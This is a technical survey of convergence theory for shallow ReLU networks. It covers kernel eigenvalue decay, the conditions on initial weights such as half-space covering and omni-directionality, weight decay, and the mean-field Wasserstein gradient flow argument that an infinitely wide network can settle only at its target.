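For inputs spread evenly over a circle, the eigenvalues of A follow from an elementary integral. The eigenfunctions are the constant and the waves cos ℓθ and sin ℓθ. For even ℓ the eigenvalue is

(1/(2π²)) · (1/(ℓ+1)² + 1/(ℓ−1)²),

which approaches 1/(π²ℓ²). For ℓ = 1 it is 1/8, and for every other odd ℓ it is zero.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Time to cut its squared size by a factor of 100 |
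|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.101 | 23 |
| cos θ | 0.125 | 18 |
| cos 2θ | 0.056 | 41 |
| cos 3θ | 0 | never |
| cos 4θ | 0.0077 | 301 |
| cos 5θ | 0 | never |
| cos 20θ | 0.00026 | 9,000 |

The zeros arise because the network has no biases. Without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x, so the only waves with odd ℓ that the network can represent are those with ℓ = 1, regardless of its width or how far its neurons move. For the target cos³θ = ¾cos θ + ¼cos 3θ and an initial output of zero, the loss falls to a tenth of its initial value and stays there. When a finite sample contains no opposite inputs, this limitation doesn't show in the training loss, because the network can fit every sampled value and still be wrong at the opposite points.

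On higher-dimensional spheres, a network without biases also cannot learn harmonics of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on. Su and Yang showed that with biases every eigenvalue on the sphere is positive, so in the infinitely wide network every component of the error eventually decays.

The eigenvalues' decay rate depends on a kink in the kernel. As two inputs move apart, K drops in proportion to the angle between them, because the angle determines the share of neurons active on only one of the inputs. Velikanov and Yarotsky applied a 1970 theorem of Birman and Solomjak on integral operators to this kink. For networks with biases and inputs spread smoothly over a D-dimensional space, they found that λₖ falls like k^(−(1+1/D)). *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) gives the same exponent, written as (d+1)/d, for general domains.

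The unit sphere in d dimensions is a (d−1)-dimensional surface, so the exponent is d/(d−1). In terms of the degree ℓ, the eigenvalues fall like ℓ^(−d), which agrees with the result for the circle. A lemma in Welper (2023), *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks*, shows that the eigenvalues for ReLU networks with biases fall no faster than ℓ^(−d).

This turns the smoothness of a target into a rate. Suppose f* has s square-integrable derivatives on the sphere, where s need not be a whole number, and the initial output is zero. The harmonics above degree ℓ then contribute at most order ℓ^(−2s) to the squared error. By time t, training has removed the degrees up to about t^(1/d), so the loss is at most of order

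t^(−2s/d).

For s = 2, the rate is t^(−1) in four dimensions, t^(−0.4) in ten and t^(−0.04) in a hundred. At these rates, reducing the loss by another factor of 100 multiplies the training time by 100, 100,000 and 10⁵⁰, respectively. Guaranteeing even a t^(−1) rate in d dimensions requires a target with d/2 derivatives.

Velikanov and Yarotsky computed the exponent for two kinds of target in D-dimensional space. It is 1/(D+1) for a function that is 1 inside a region with a smooth boundary and 0 outside, and 3/(D+1) for the output of another wide, randomly initialised ReLU network. If the trained network's initial output is random, the exponent is at most 3/(D+1) even for very smooth targets, because training also has to remove that rough initial function. Pairing the neurons avoids this limit.

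Their experiments with 3,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs in two and four dimensions agreed with both exponents. They trained both layers. Their calculation, which assumes an effectively infinite width and a linear training equation, gives the same exponents for deeper ReLU networks. In higher dimensions, the eigenvalues follow their power law only at larger k, so the predicted decay may appear late in training.

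A smoother activation slows training. Replacing ReLU with max(z, 0)² weakens the kernel's singularity, so the eigenvalues fall faster, like k^(−(1+3/D)).

### Smooth targets and networks of finite width

An actual network has finitely many neurons, and its kernel moves a little during training. Gentile and Welper (2022), in *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d*, controlled both effects for

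f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ max(x − bᵢ, 0)

on the interval from −1 to 1. The output weights stay fixed at ±1, and gradient flow trains only the biases bᵢ, which start at uniformly random positions. The loss is the squared error over the whole interval. No finite width is large compared with this infinite sample, so smoothness of the target has to replace over-parameterisation.

The eigenfunctions here are sine waves, and the eigenvalues fall like k^(−2). Write |r|ₛ for the norm that multiplies the k-th squared coefficient by about k^(2s), so that |r|₀ is the usual mean-square size. In the infinitely wide network, |r|₀² falls at a speed of order |r|₋₁². This can be tiny if the residual oscillates rapidly, but Gentile and Welper rule that out with the interpolation inequality

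|r|₀^(1+1/s) ≤ |r|₋₁ · |r|ₛ^(1/s).

As long as |r|ₛ stays bounded, the loss L satisfies L′ ≤ −c·L^(1+1/s), which gives a polynomial rate with p = s. Without perturbations, |r|ₛ never grows under the same flow, so it stays bounded.

At finite width, the deviations of the kernel add a positive term of order εL, with ε = m^(−(1−s)/(2(2−s))). The loss is then guaranteed to fall only while L^(1/s) exceeds a multiple of ε. The theorem, which requires 0 < s < ½, therefore guarantees exponential decay at a rate of order ε down to a floor of order ε^s. This is consistent with the polynomial rate, because reaching the floor takes a time T of about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and the loss is then about T^(−s). Wider networks have a lower floor but a slower guaranteed exponential rate.

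The guarantee is weak because even as s approaches ½, the typical error at the floor falls only like m^(−1/24), so halving it takes about 17 million times as many neurons. Piecewise linear functions with evenly spaced breakpoints achieve error of order m^(−1/2) for such targets.

Gentile and Welper tested a Gaussian bump, a cusp and a jump as targets, with 100 random starts each. At 1,000 neurons with fixed output weights, the error fell with width at exponents of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.13 respectively, all larger than 1/24 but smaller than evenly spaced breakpoints allow. These runs used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and the biases moved further than the theory permits.

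Welper (2024), in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, states the same result for gradient descent on this network. While the loss is above the floor, it decays exponentially in the number of steps, at a rate of order η·ε per step, where η is the step size.

However, the theorem allows the step size η to grow with the width, which cannot be right. The largest eigenvalue of the limiting operator is 8/π², about 0.81, so in a very wide network a step size above 2/0.81, or about 2.5, makes the leading component of the residual grow at every step. The proof treats the residual as unchanged within a step, which is reasonable only for small steps. The argument looks repairable for step sizes below about 2.5.

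Both of Welper's papers also treat deep networks with inputs on a sphere. The gradient-flow theorem covers training of every layer except the first and last, and the gradient-descent theorem covers training of only the second-to-last layer. Neither theorem applies to ReLU, because the proofs need a smoother activation. They also assume that the eigenvalues of the activation's kernel decay no faster than polynomially, which is known for ReLU but which Welper checked only numerically for the smoother activations.

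### Deep ReLU networks and noisy samples

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* studies deep ReLU networks in which gradient descent trains all hidden layers on n possibly noisy observations while the output weights stay fixed. The paper measures the smoothness of the target by a number ζ for which Σ cₖ²/λₖ^(2ζ) is finite, where cₖ now refers to the target itself.

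Let t be the number of steps times the step size, and let q be the number of layers. Up to logarithms, the population risk above the noise level is at most of order

t^(−2ζ) + (t^γ + t^(1−2ζ))/n + t/n² + q^(14/3)·t⁴/m^(1/3),

where γ is 1/α if the eigenvalues fall like k^(−α). The first term is the polynomial decay derived above, since with cₖ² = k^(−β) any value of 2ζ below (β−1)/α is allowed. The terms with n account for the finite sample and its noise, and the last term for the finite width.

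The width term and part of the sample error grow with t, so training should stop early, after about n^(1/(2ζ+γ)) steps. If 2ζ + γ > 1, the risk is then of order n^(−2ζ/(2ζ+γ)) up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate under these assumptions. For ζ = ½ and γ = 1, this means about √n steps and a risk of order n^(−1/2). The required width is polynomial in n, the depth and the dimension, but in this example it grows like n^7.5 even at fixed depth and dimension. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen observation per step, reaches the same rate.

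### The cost of neurons that stay in place

In one dimension, each neuron contributes a breakpoint to a piecewise linear function, and a good fit puts more breakpoints where the target bends sharply. Gentile and Welper point out that their theory rules out this uneven placement, because it keeps the breakpoints close to their uniform starting positions. In their experiments, however, the breakpoints eventually moved and adapted to the target.

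Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, gives an example of how breakpoint placement affects the error bound. For the target |x − ½|^1.25 on [0, 1], drawing m breakpoints at random from the best distribution gives an error of order m^(−1/2). The same theorem gives no bound for uniformly drawn breakpoints, because the variance it relies on is infinite. Welper concludes that convergence proofs based on linearised training cannot match the full approximation power of these networks.

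## Which initial weights suffice: half-spaces and uniform directions

In the fixed-kernel regime, a network fits its sample because it starts with so many random neurons. When neurons can move, far fewer may be enough, but training can fail if they start in the wrong places. The conditions that rule out this failure range from a mild one, which a few dozen neurons usually meet, to one that no finite network can meet.

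### Inputs outside every active half-space

As in the fixed-kernel proof, a neuron receives gradient only from inputs in its active half-space. This also applies to its output weight when training changes both layers. If an input lies outside the active half-spaces of all m neurons, the network outputs zero there, and the input contributes nothing to the gradient, however large its error is.

When no neuron is active on an input, only training on the other inputs can make one active. Suppose the network has no biases, a neuron with weight vector w and a positive output weight is active on x₁ but not on x₂, and the output at x₁ is too low. Training moves w in the direction of x₁, which changes w·x₂ at a rate proportional to x₁·x₂. If the angle between the two inputs is less than 90 degrees, the neuron may eventually become active on x₂. If the angle is 90 degrees, w·x₂ does not change. When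 all inputs are orthogonal, the network therefore never fits an input on which no neuron is active at the start.

*Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example of a single neuron in d dimensions. A quarter of its weights never move, because the inputs that would change them stay inactive. The loss stays at or above 1/(8d) under gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and gradient flow.

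### How many neurons reach every input

A half-space covering condition rules out such starts. For a finite sample with nonzero target values, the natural version requires that, for every input x, some neuron is active on x and has an output weight with the same sign as the target value y. The sign matters because a neuron with a positive output weight can only add to the output.

If the input weights have a uniformly random direction and the output weight has a random sign, a neuron is active on x with probability ½ and has the right sign with probability ½. It is therefore suitable for x with probability ¼. All m neurons are unsuitable with probability (¾)^m, so the probability that at least one of n inputs lacks a suitable neuron is at most

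n(¾)^m.

For n = 1,000, this bound is 1.006 per cent with 40 neurons and 0.75 per cent with 41. For a million inputs, only 65 neurons are needed to bring it below 1 per cent. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the inputs.

Covering every direction in d-dimensional space is much harder when d is large. The active half-spaces miss a direction x if wᵢ·x ≤ 0 for every neuron, so all the input weights lie in one half-space. Wendel's theorem (1962) gives the probability of this for m independent random vectors in general position whose distribution is symmetric about the origin. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) states it as the probability of getting fewer than d heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

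With m = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so fewer than d heads is as likely as fewer than d tails, and each has probability ½. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) also notes that 2d is the smallest number of vectors with at least an even chance of surrounding the origin. With d vectors or fewer, the chance is zero.

In 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 random neurons thus have an even chance of covering every direction, while 41 are enough to reach 1,000 given inputs with the right signs. In the plane, 29 neurons cover every direction with both output signs, except with probability below 1 per cent. Those 29 suffice for any number of inputs, so the bound n(¾)^m calls for more neurons than necessary when the sample is large and the dimension is low.

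A weight change that helps the network fit one input can harm its fit to another, so reaching an input does not guarantee fitting it. *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2021) describes each random neuron as "capturing" about half of the examples. The paper studies classification with the logistic loss, fixed output weights and a ReLU with a smoothed kink, for inputs in four clusters. If clusters with different labels are far enough apart, many neurons improve the output on each example, while the harmful contributions tend to cancel. After one step of gradient descent, the loss is small enough for another theorem in the paper to apply, and it then falls at least as fast as 1/t. The width only needs to be a power of log(nd/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

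### A quantity that training conserves

The relative size of a neuron's input and output weights also matters, because gradient flow preserves the difference of their squares. For a neuron with a bias, write z = w·x + b, let r be the residual at x and let E stand for the average over the data. On the mean-field clock,

da/dt = −E[r·max(z, 0)], dw/dt = −a·E[r·x·1(z > 0)], db/dt = −a·E[r·1(z > 0)],

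where 1(z > 0) is 1 on active inputs and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the first equation by a gives

½ d(a²)/dt = −a·E[r·max(z, 0)].

Taking the product of the second equation with w and of the third with b, and adding them, gives

½ d(|w|² + b²)/dt = −a·E[r·z·1(z > 0)].

The right-hand sides are equal because max(z, 0) = z·1(z > 0), so |w|² + b² − a² stays constant for every neuron. In gradient descent with step size η, the terms of order η cancel in the same way, so this quantity changes only by order η² per step.

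For example, a neuron that starts with a = 0.5 and |(w, b)| = 1 has the constant 0.75. If a grows to 2, then |(w, b)| grows to √4.75, or about 2.18. |(w, b)| never falls below √0.75, or about 0.87, however the neuron moves.

Wojtowytsch requires the input weights to start at least as large as the output weight, so that |a| ≤ |(w, b)| at all times. Without this condition, a neuron's velocity can jump when its input weights are near zero. In one dimension with b = 0, a neuron with w = 0.001 is active on positive inputs, and one with w = −0.001 is active on negative inputs. The two are almost the same point in weight space, but their gradients come from different data. If a = 1 for both, their velocities can differ by order 1. Under the condition, |a| is at most 0.001 here, so both input weights move very slowly, and the jump disappears as the input weights go to zero.

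With this restriction, Wojtowytsch proves that the Wasserstein gradient flow exists and is unique. The proof also requires that a small rotation of a hyperplane changes the amount of data on each side only slightly. Bounded densities that decay fast enough meet this condition, but finite samples do not. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same conserved quantity for ReLU networks with the logistic loss, and proves that a flow exists but not that it is unique.

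### Logarithmic width for nearly orthogonal inputs

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, make the opposite assumption, |a| ≥ |w|. If the output weight a starts strictly larger, it can never pass through zero, because |w|² − a² starts negative and would be non-negative at a = 0. A neuron whose output weight starts with the right sign for an input therefore keeps that sign.

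They show what can go wrong otherwise, using two neurons and two orthogonal inputs. Both neurons start active on both inputs, with very small output weights. The target is large and positive at x₁ and smaller and negative at x₂. The larger error at x₁ makes both output weights positive, even if one started negative. Training then lowers each neuron's w·x₂ to reduce the output at x₂, until both neurons are inactive there. The output at x₂ then stays at zero, so the loss never falls below y₂²/4.

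Their convergence theorem concerns gradient flow on both layers with the factor 1/m. It has three conditions:

- the output weights start at least as large as the input weights;
- the width m is at least 4·log(n/ε), where ε is the allowed probability of failure;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal.

For inputs of length 1 and target values of ±1, the last condition means that the matrix of inner products xⱼ·xₖ differs from the identity by less than 1/√n in operator norm. The training error then converges to zero with probability at least 1 − ε, and it eventually decays exponentially at a rate at least of order 1/n.

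The width comes from the bound n(¾)^m. For 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 47 neurons because it rounds the constant 1/log(4/3) ≈ 3.48 up to 4. The proof uses only the covering condition, so the 41 neurons in the example suffice.

The 41 neurons suffice for a sample of 1,000 inputs only if the inputs are also nearly orthogonal. Dana and colleagues show that random inputs satisfy this with high probability if the dimension d is at least a constant times n². For independent inputs with no preferred direction, the matrix of inner products typically differs from the identity by about 2√(n/d). This is below 1/√n once d exceeds 4n², which is four million for n = 1,000. In that many dimensions, covering every direction with probability ½ would take eight million neurons.

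The proof is easiest to follow for orthogonal inputs of length 1. The loss then satisfies

−L′/L ≥ (2/n) · min (1/m) Σ aⱼ²,

where the sum runs over the neurons active on a given input and the minimum is over the inputs. The loss therefore keeps falling as long as every input has an active neuron.

For an input x with a positive target value, training lowers w·x in neurons with positive output weights only while the output at x is above the target. The output can be positive only if at least one of these neurons is active, and once the output drops below the target, training raises w·x again for the active ones. The largest w·x among these neurons therefore never reaches zero. The same argument with reversed signs covers negative targets.

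Small correlations between the inputs only slightly disturb this mechanism. The proof bounds the disturbance by the initial loss, and this step works as printed if L(0) is at most half the largest squared target value. Networks with zero initial output satisfy this condition, and order-one weights in high dimension come close. Dana and colleagues state their theorem for initial weights of any scale, but for very large initial outputs this step would need weaker correlations than they assume.

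The bound on the rate again relies on |aⱼ| ≥ |wⱼ|, which implies that (1/m) Σ aⱼ² is at least |f(x)| for an input of length 1. As the fit improves, |f(x)| approaches |y|. With target values of ±1, the eventual rate is at least (2 − √2)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 0.00059, so reducing the loss by a factor of 100 takes at most about 7,900 units of time late in training.

Training can be much faster than that, because the weights of neurons that fit many inputs grow large. Suppose a single neuron with |a| = |w| fits n orthonormal inputs, all with the target value 1. At the end of training, aw·x = 1 for every input, so |w| = √n/|a| and therefore a² = √n. Near this point, the loss decays at a rate between 2/√n and 4/√n. For n = 1,000, reducing the loss by a factor of 100 at this rate takes at most 73 units of time. Early in training, when a² is about 1, the rate is of order 1/n.

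For orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues prove that the eventual rate lies between orders 1/n and 1/√n at fixed width. Initial weights chosen to assign each neuron its own group of inputs can produce any power of n in between. They conjecture that ordinary random weights give 1/√n with high probability, and their experiments with 500 networks in 2,000 dimensions are consistent with this.

The logarithmic width cannot be improved much when the inputs are orthogonal. The published proof of this lower bound contains a reversed inequality, but a direct calculation gives a bound of the same order. Even if signs are ignored, the network reaches all n inputs with probability at most (1 − 2^(−m))^n, so m must be at least 17 for 1,000 inputs and a success probability of 99 per cent.

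The input dimension the theorem requires, by contrast, looks far higher than necessary. Dana and colleagues trained networks of about 39 neurons on random inputs in 100 dimensions. Training almost always succeeded with up to 2,900 inputs and almost never with more than 3,100. At fixed width, this threshold grew in proportion to the dimension d, whereas the theorem covers only about √d inputs.

### Every direction at infinite width

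For arbitrary targets and input distributions, theorists use stronger conditions on the initial weights. Wojtowytsch calls an initial parameter distribution omni-directional if it gives positive probability to every open cone of admissible parameters. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points, and parameters are admissible if |a| < |(w, b)|. The convergence theorem for infinitely wide networks assumes an omni-directional initial distribution.

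One example is the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] × S^d, where a is uniform on [−1, 1] and (w, b) is independently uniform on the unit sphere S^d in d + 1 dimensions. The output weights are small enough because |a| ≤ 1 = |(w, b)|. The distribution is also omni-directional. Any admissible open cone contains a point (a, w, b), and dividing that point by |(w, b)| gives another point in the cone, with (w, b) on the unit sphere and |a| < 1. Because the cone is open, it also contains a neighbourhood of the new point. This neighbourhood covers a patch of [−1, 1] × S^d with positive area, so the cone has positive probability.

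Some neurons with Gaussian weights violate the size condition. If a and all entries of w and b are independent standard Gaussians, |a| exceeds |(w, b)| for about 29 per cent of neurons with one-dimensional inputs and 0.7 per cent with ten-dimensional inputs. Wojtowytsch points out that |(w, b)| concentrates near √d, so violations are rare in high dimension as long as |a| is well below √d.

No finite network is omni-directional. Its m neurons lie on at most m rays from the origin, so a sufficiently narrow open cone around any other admissible direction contains no neuron. A large network can only approximate the condition, and the number of neurons needed grows quickly with dimension. For ten-dimensional inputs with biases, placing a neuron within 10 degrees of every admissible direction takes well over a billion neurons, whereas 22 neurons are enough for an even chance that their active half-spaces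 cover every direction.

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) uses a similar condition. It requires every continuous path from a small sphere around the origin to a larger one to meet the support of the initial distribution. A finite set of points fails this condition in two or more dimensions, because a path can go around them. To avoid the kink in the ReLU, the paper's ReLU theorem replaces each weight by its signed square and gives every neuron a fixed output sign. The initial distribution must then cover a full sphere of input weights for each sign.

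Their 2018 paper has an earlier version of the experiment with a four-neuron target, in which 10 trained neurons were enough. Training therefore does not always need the wide coverage of directions that the proofs use.

The weaker condition of positive probability in every half-space of input weights ensures that every possible input activates some neurons, but it is not enough for convergence to arbitrary targets. In the plane, for example, three directions 120 degrees apart, each with both output signs, satisfy the condition but give only six distinct neurons. Gradient flow can move these neurons, but neurons that start identical stay identical, so the network can never match a target that needs seven. An omni-directional distribution does not have this limitation. No published convergence theorem for infinitely wide ReLU networks appears to rest on the half-space condition alone.

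The condition of Dana and colleagues is incompatible with omni-directionality, because an omni-directional distribution always includes neurons with |a| < |(w, b)|. Their theory keeps the sign of every output weight fixed to fit a finite sample, while the omni-directional theory prevents the input weights from vanishing abruptly when the data form a continuous distribution. The default initialisation of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, is closer to the omni-directional case, since according to Dana and colleagues it is very unlikely to give all neurons |a| ≥ |w|.

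### Initial scale and weight decay

Omni-directionality does not constrain the overall scale of the initial weights, because every cone contains both small and large weights. On a finite sample, that scale can determine whether training succeeds. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier result of Boursier and Flammarion that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to a local minimum with positive error if the initial weights are small enough. Early in training, small neurons can all turn towards the same few directions before the network's output has changed much, leaving too few directions to fit the sample. This does not contradict Wojtowytsch's results, which exclude finite samples.

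Their own work adds weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The loss becomes the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of all squared weights, with a small λ > 0. Training must now fit the data with weights that are as small as possible, which is harder than fitting the data alone. In a network without biases, the previously conserved quantity |w|² − a² now shrinks like e^(−4λt), so the input and output weights of each neuron slowly become equal in size.

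Boursier and colleagues first count regions of weight space. Each neuron has an activation pattern, the list of inputs on which it is active. In d dimensions, n inputs in general position allow

2 Σ C(n − 1, i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

patterns, where C denotes the binomial coefficient. Dividing this number by 2^n gives the probability in Wendel's theorem. For 1,000 inputs in three dimensions there are 999,002 patterns, or about two million combinations of a pattern and an output sign.

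Each choice of activation pattern and sign for every neuron defines one region. If the width is at least of order min(n^d, 2^n)·log(n/ε), all but a fraction ε of the non-empty regions contain a global minimum of the penalised loss and no other local minimum. The proof is a coupon-collector argument. Some global minimum needs at most n + 1 nonzero neurons, and a sufficiently wide random network already contains neurons with all the required patterns. The fraction ε counts every region equally, but some regions are much larger than others, so random initial weights land in them more often.

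With small initial weights, gradient flow with weight decay can fail to minimise the penalised loss at any width. For any d ≥ 3, Boursier and colleagues construct samples of d inputs in d dimensions, with target values that are linear in the input. All neurons start with |w| = |a| = α. If α is small enough, and λ is small compared with a power of α, gradient flow converges with probability at least 1 − (¾)^m to a network that computes the same function as a single neuron. The ¾ comes from the same count as before, since the proof needs one neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on some input. The final mean squared error is at most of order λ², so the network fits the data almost perfectly. But its weights are larger than necessary, because two different neurons could achieve a lower penalised loss. The threshold for α depends on the random initial directions, so the theorem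 does not give a single α that works for every draw.

The evidence for large initial weights is experimental. Training from large weights begins in the fixed-kernel regime and fits the data with nearly random input weights. Weight decay changes these weights only much later. In an experiment with 100 neurons and five-dimensional inputs, the networks fitted the data after about 1,000 passes through the sample. With large initial weights, the neurons continued to point in all five dimensions until about ten million passes, when they began to approach the solution with the smallest weights. With small initial weights, they concentrated on a few directions within the first 1,000 passes. Boursier and colleagues argue that training from large initial weights is likely to reach a global minimum when the network is wide enough for most regions to contain one, but they have not proved it.

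Making the initial weights larger does not make up for insufficient width. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal, the weight decay λ is small enough, and the initial weights have uniformly random directions. Then, at any initial scale, a network of m neurons misses the global minimum of the penalised loss with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n*), where n* is the larger of the numbers of positive and negative target values. With 1,000 orthogonal inputs and nonzero targets, n* is at least 500, so even 10¹⁰⁰ neurons would almost certainly miss this minimum. Without weight decay, 41 neurons with large enough output weights fit the same sample with probability above 99 per cent.

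## Why an infinitely wide network can settle only at the target

A finite network can stop at weights where the error is still large. If the network is infinitely wide and its initial weights are omni-directional, then under some technical conditions training can converge only to the target. Chizat and Bach proved the first theorem of this kind in 2018, for networks that depend smoothly on their weights, and Wojtowytsch extended it to ReLU networks in 2020. Neither proved that training always converges.

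### All neurons descend one potential

Write θ = (a, w, b) for the parameters of one neuron and φ(θ; x) = a·max(w·x + b, 0) for its output. A parameter distribution π defines the network f(x) = ∫ φ(θ; x) dπ(θ), with residual r = f − f* and population risk R = ½E[r(x)²], where E is the average over the inputs. The potential is

V(θ) = E[r(x) φ(θ; x)].

Adding a small mass ε of neurons at θ changes the risk by about εV(θ). The potential is therefore negative at parameters where more neurons would help and positive where they would do harm. On the mean-field clock, each neuron moves downhill on it:

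dθ/dt = −∇V(θ).

Every neuron descends the same potential, which changes during training because it depends on the residual. The neurons influence each other only through this potential.

In terms of the parameter distribution, the motion becomes

∂π/∂t = div(π∇V).

This is a continuity equation, in which probability moves along −∇V and none appears or disappears. It is called a Wasserstein gradient flow because it describes steepest descent on R when the distance between parameter distributions is the root-mean-square version of the Wasserstein distance.

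A finite network is the special case in which π consists of m point masses of size 1/m at θ₁, …, θₘ. The gradient of V at θᵢ is then exactly m times the derivative of the risk with respect to θᵢ, so the flow of π is the ordinary gradient flow of the m neurons.

Along the flow, the risk falls at a speed equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons:

dR/dt = −∫ |∇V|² dπ.

### A stationary point that one neuron in a million can undo

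Training stops when ∇V is zero at every neuron, but a global minimum requires V itself to be zero everywhere, including at parameters where there are no neurons. If V is negative at some θ, adding neurons there would lower the risk. If V is positive at (a, w, b), it is negative at (−a, w, b) because V is linear in a, so adding neurons at (−a, w, b) would lower the risk. Conversely, if V is zero everywhere, the residual is orthogonal to every possible neuron. Since combinations of neurons can approximate any square-integrable function, the residual must be zero.

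A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the inputs be uniform on [−1, 1], let the target be |x|, and leave out the biases. Suppose all neurons have w > 0 and together output x on the right half of the interval. They fit that half perfectly and output zero on the left half, so the risk is 1/12. The potential V is zero for w > 0, so no neuron moves. For w < 0, V = −a|w|/6, so a neuron with negative w and positive a would grow.

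Now place a small fraction p of the neurons at a = 1, w = −1. If u is the share of the required output on the left that these neurons supply, then u starts at p and follows

du/dt = u(1 − u)/3,

while the risk is (1 − u)²/12. For p equal to one in a million, the risk falls by less than 0.2 per cent in the first 20 units of time. The new neurons supply half the required output at about t = 41, and by t = 60 the risk is below a hundred-thousandth of its initial value. By then their weights are about a thousand times larger than at the start.

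The proof for general targets shows that some neurons always lie where they can grow in this way. It first needs a limit on how fast the weights can grow overall.

### The weights grow slower than linearly

Let N = ∫ |θ|² dπ be the second moment of the parameter distribution, which is the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the neurons. Along the flow, dN/dt = −2∫ θ·∇V dπ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the formula for dR/dt give

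dN/dt ≤ 2√N · √(−dR/dt), or equivalently d√N/dt ≤ √(−dR/dt).

Integrating from a time T to a later time t and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again yields

√N(t) ≤ √N(T) + √((t − T)(R(T) − R(t))).

Squaring this gives

N(t) ≤ 2N(T) + 2(t − T)(R(T) − R(t)).

With T = 0, the second moment N(t) is at most 2N(0) + 2R(0)t, so it grows at most linearly. It actually grows more slowly, because the risk never rises and cannot fall below zero, so it converges. For any ε > 0, there is a time T after which the risk falls by less than ε in total, and from then on N grows by at most about 2ε per unit of time. Since ε is arbitrary, N(t)/t tends to zero.

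The argument uses nothing specific to ReLU. If the neurons move a root-mean-square distance D within a time t, the risk falls by at least D²/t, and it can fall by only a finite amount in total.

### A non-zero limit would make some neurons grow exponentially

The next step does use the form of ReLU. Multiplying a, w and b by λ > 0 multiplies a neuron's output by λ², so V(λθ) = λ²V(θ). Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives θ·∇V = 2V, so along the path of a neuron

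d|θ|²/dt = −4V(θ).

A neuron grows wherever the potential is negative.

Suppose that the potential V and its gradient converge as t → ∞, uniformly on bounded sets of parameters, and that the limit g of V is not zero everywhere. Replacing a with −a reverses the sign of g, so g is negative somewhere. For a small enough c > 0, the parameters with g(θ) < −c|θ|² form a non-empty open cone C.

From some time T on, V is close enough to g that V(θ) ≤ −(c/2)|θ|² throughout C. While a neuron stays in C, its |θ|² therefore grows at least as fast as e^(2ct).

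Neurons that are in C after time T also stay there. The direction θ/|θ| of a neuron moves downhill on the unit sphere, along the part of −∇V tangent to the sphere. The edge of C on the sphere is the level set g = −c. If the slope of g along the sphere is not zero anywhere on this edge, moving downhill on g from the edge leads into C. The slope then has a positive minimum there, so the small remaining difference between V and g cannot reverse the motion once t is large.

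The last step is to show that C contains neurons at time T. Because ∇V doubles when θ doubles, two neurons on the same ray from the origin remain on a common ray, so the flow maps cones to cones. The flow is also reversible, so the neurons in C at time T come from another open cone at time 0. An omni-directional initial distribution gives every admissible open cone positive probability. A positive fraction of the neurons is therefore in C at time T, and their growth makes N exponentially large.

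This contradicts N(t)/t → 0. If the potential has a limit, that limit must be zero.

The fraction of neurons in C can be tiny, because Wojtowytsch bounds the density of neuron directions from below only by a quantity that shrinks exponentially with time. The contradiction still holds, since any positive quantity that grows exponentially eventually exceeds a linear bound, but the argument doesn't show how long this takes.

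### From a vanishing potential to a vanishing error

If the potential tends to zero, then the average of r times any fixed neuron tends to zero, but the risk may not. For example, if r is sin(tx) on an interval, this average tends to zero as t grows because the positive and negative parts cancel more and more closely, but the mean square of r stays near ½.

The second moment rules out such a residual as well. Averaging d|θ|²/dt = −4V over all neurons gives dN/dt = −4E[r·f]. Substituting f = f* + r, we get

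−dN/dt = 8R + 4E[r·f*].

If V tends to zero, so does E[r·f*], since combinations of neurons approximate f* and the mean square of r stays bounded. If R stayed above some δ > 0, N would eventually decrease by at least 4δ per unit of time and become negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. So the risk must tend to zero.

Conversely, V is zero whenever the risk R is zero. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which shows that |V(θ)| is at most √(2R) times the root-mean-square output of a neuron at θ.

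### The exact theorem

Wojtowytsch combines these steps to show that, under the assumptions below, R tends to its smallest possible value if and only if V and ∇V converge to a unique limit as t → ∞, uniformly on bounded sets. In that case the limit is zero.

V and its gradient cannot become arbitrarily rough during training, so a standard compactness argument shows that every sequence of times contains a subsequence along which both converge. Different subsequences could have different limits, but the theorem requires the limit to be unique.

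For the square loss, the potential converges exactly when the average of f(x)ψ(x) over the inputs converges for every fixed square-integrable function ψ, where f is the network's output. The network therefore reaches the target unless one of these averages fails to converge.

The earlier theorem of Chizat and Bach requires the parameter distribution itself to converge in Wasserstein distance, and shows that the limit is then a global minimum. This requirement can fail even when the network's output stays the same. Suppose a fraction 1/n of the neurons sits at distance √n from the origin in a fixed direction, and the rest sit at the origin. The output is the same for every n, but as n grows, nearly all the probability moves to the origin, where neurons output zero. The distribution therefore has no limit in Wasserstein distance. The appendix of their paper relaxes the requirement so that only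 the distribution of neuron directions, with each neuron weighted by |θ|², has to converge.

Wojtowytsch's theorem allows targets that no parameter distribution with a finite second moment represents exactly, but both versions exclude them. A target with a jump is an example, because a network with finite N is continuous. If training succeeds on such a target, a corollary in the paper implies that N grows without bound, though more slowly than t.

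For differentiable activations, Chizat and Bach also conclude that if the infinitely wide network comes within ε/2 of the minimum by time T, a wide enough finite network comes within ε by the same time. The finite network's risk cannot rise afterwards, so it stays within ε. The theorem does not give the required width.

### What the loss and the data must satisfy

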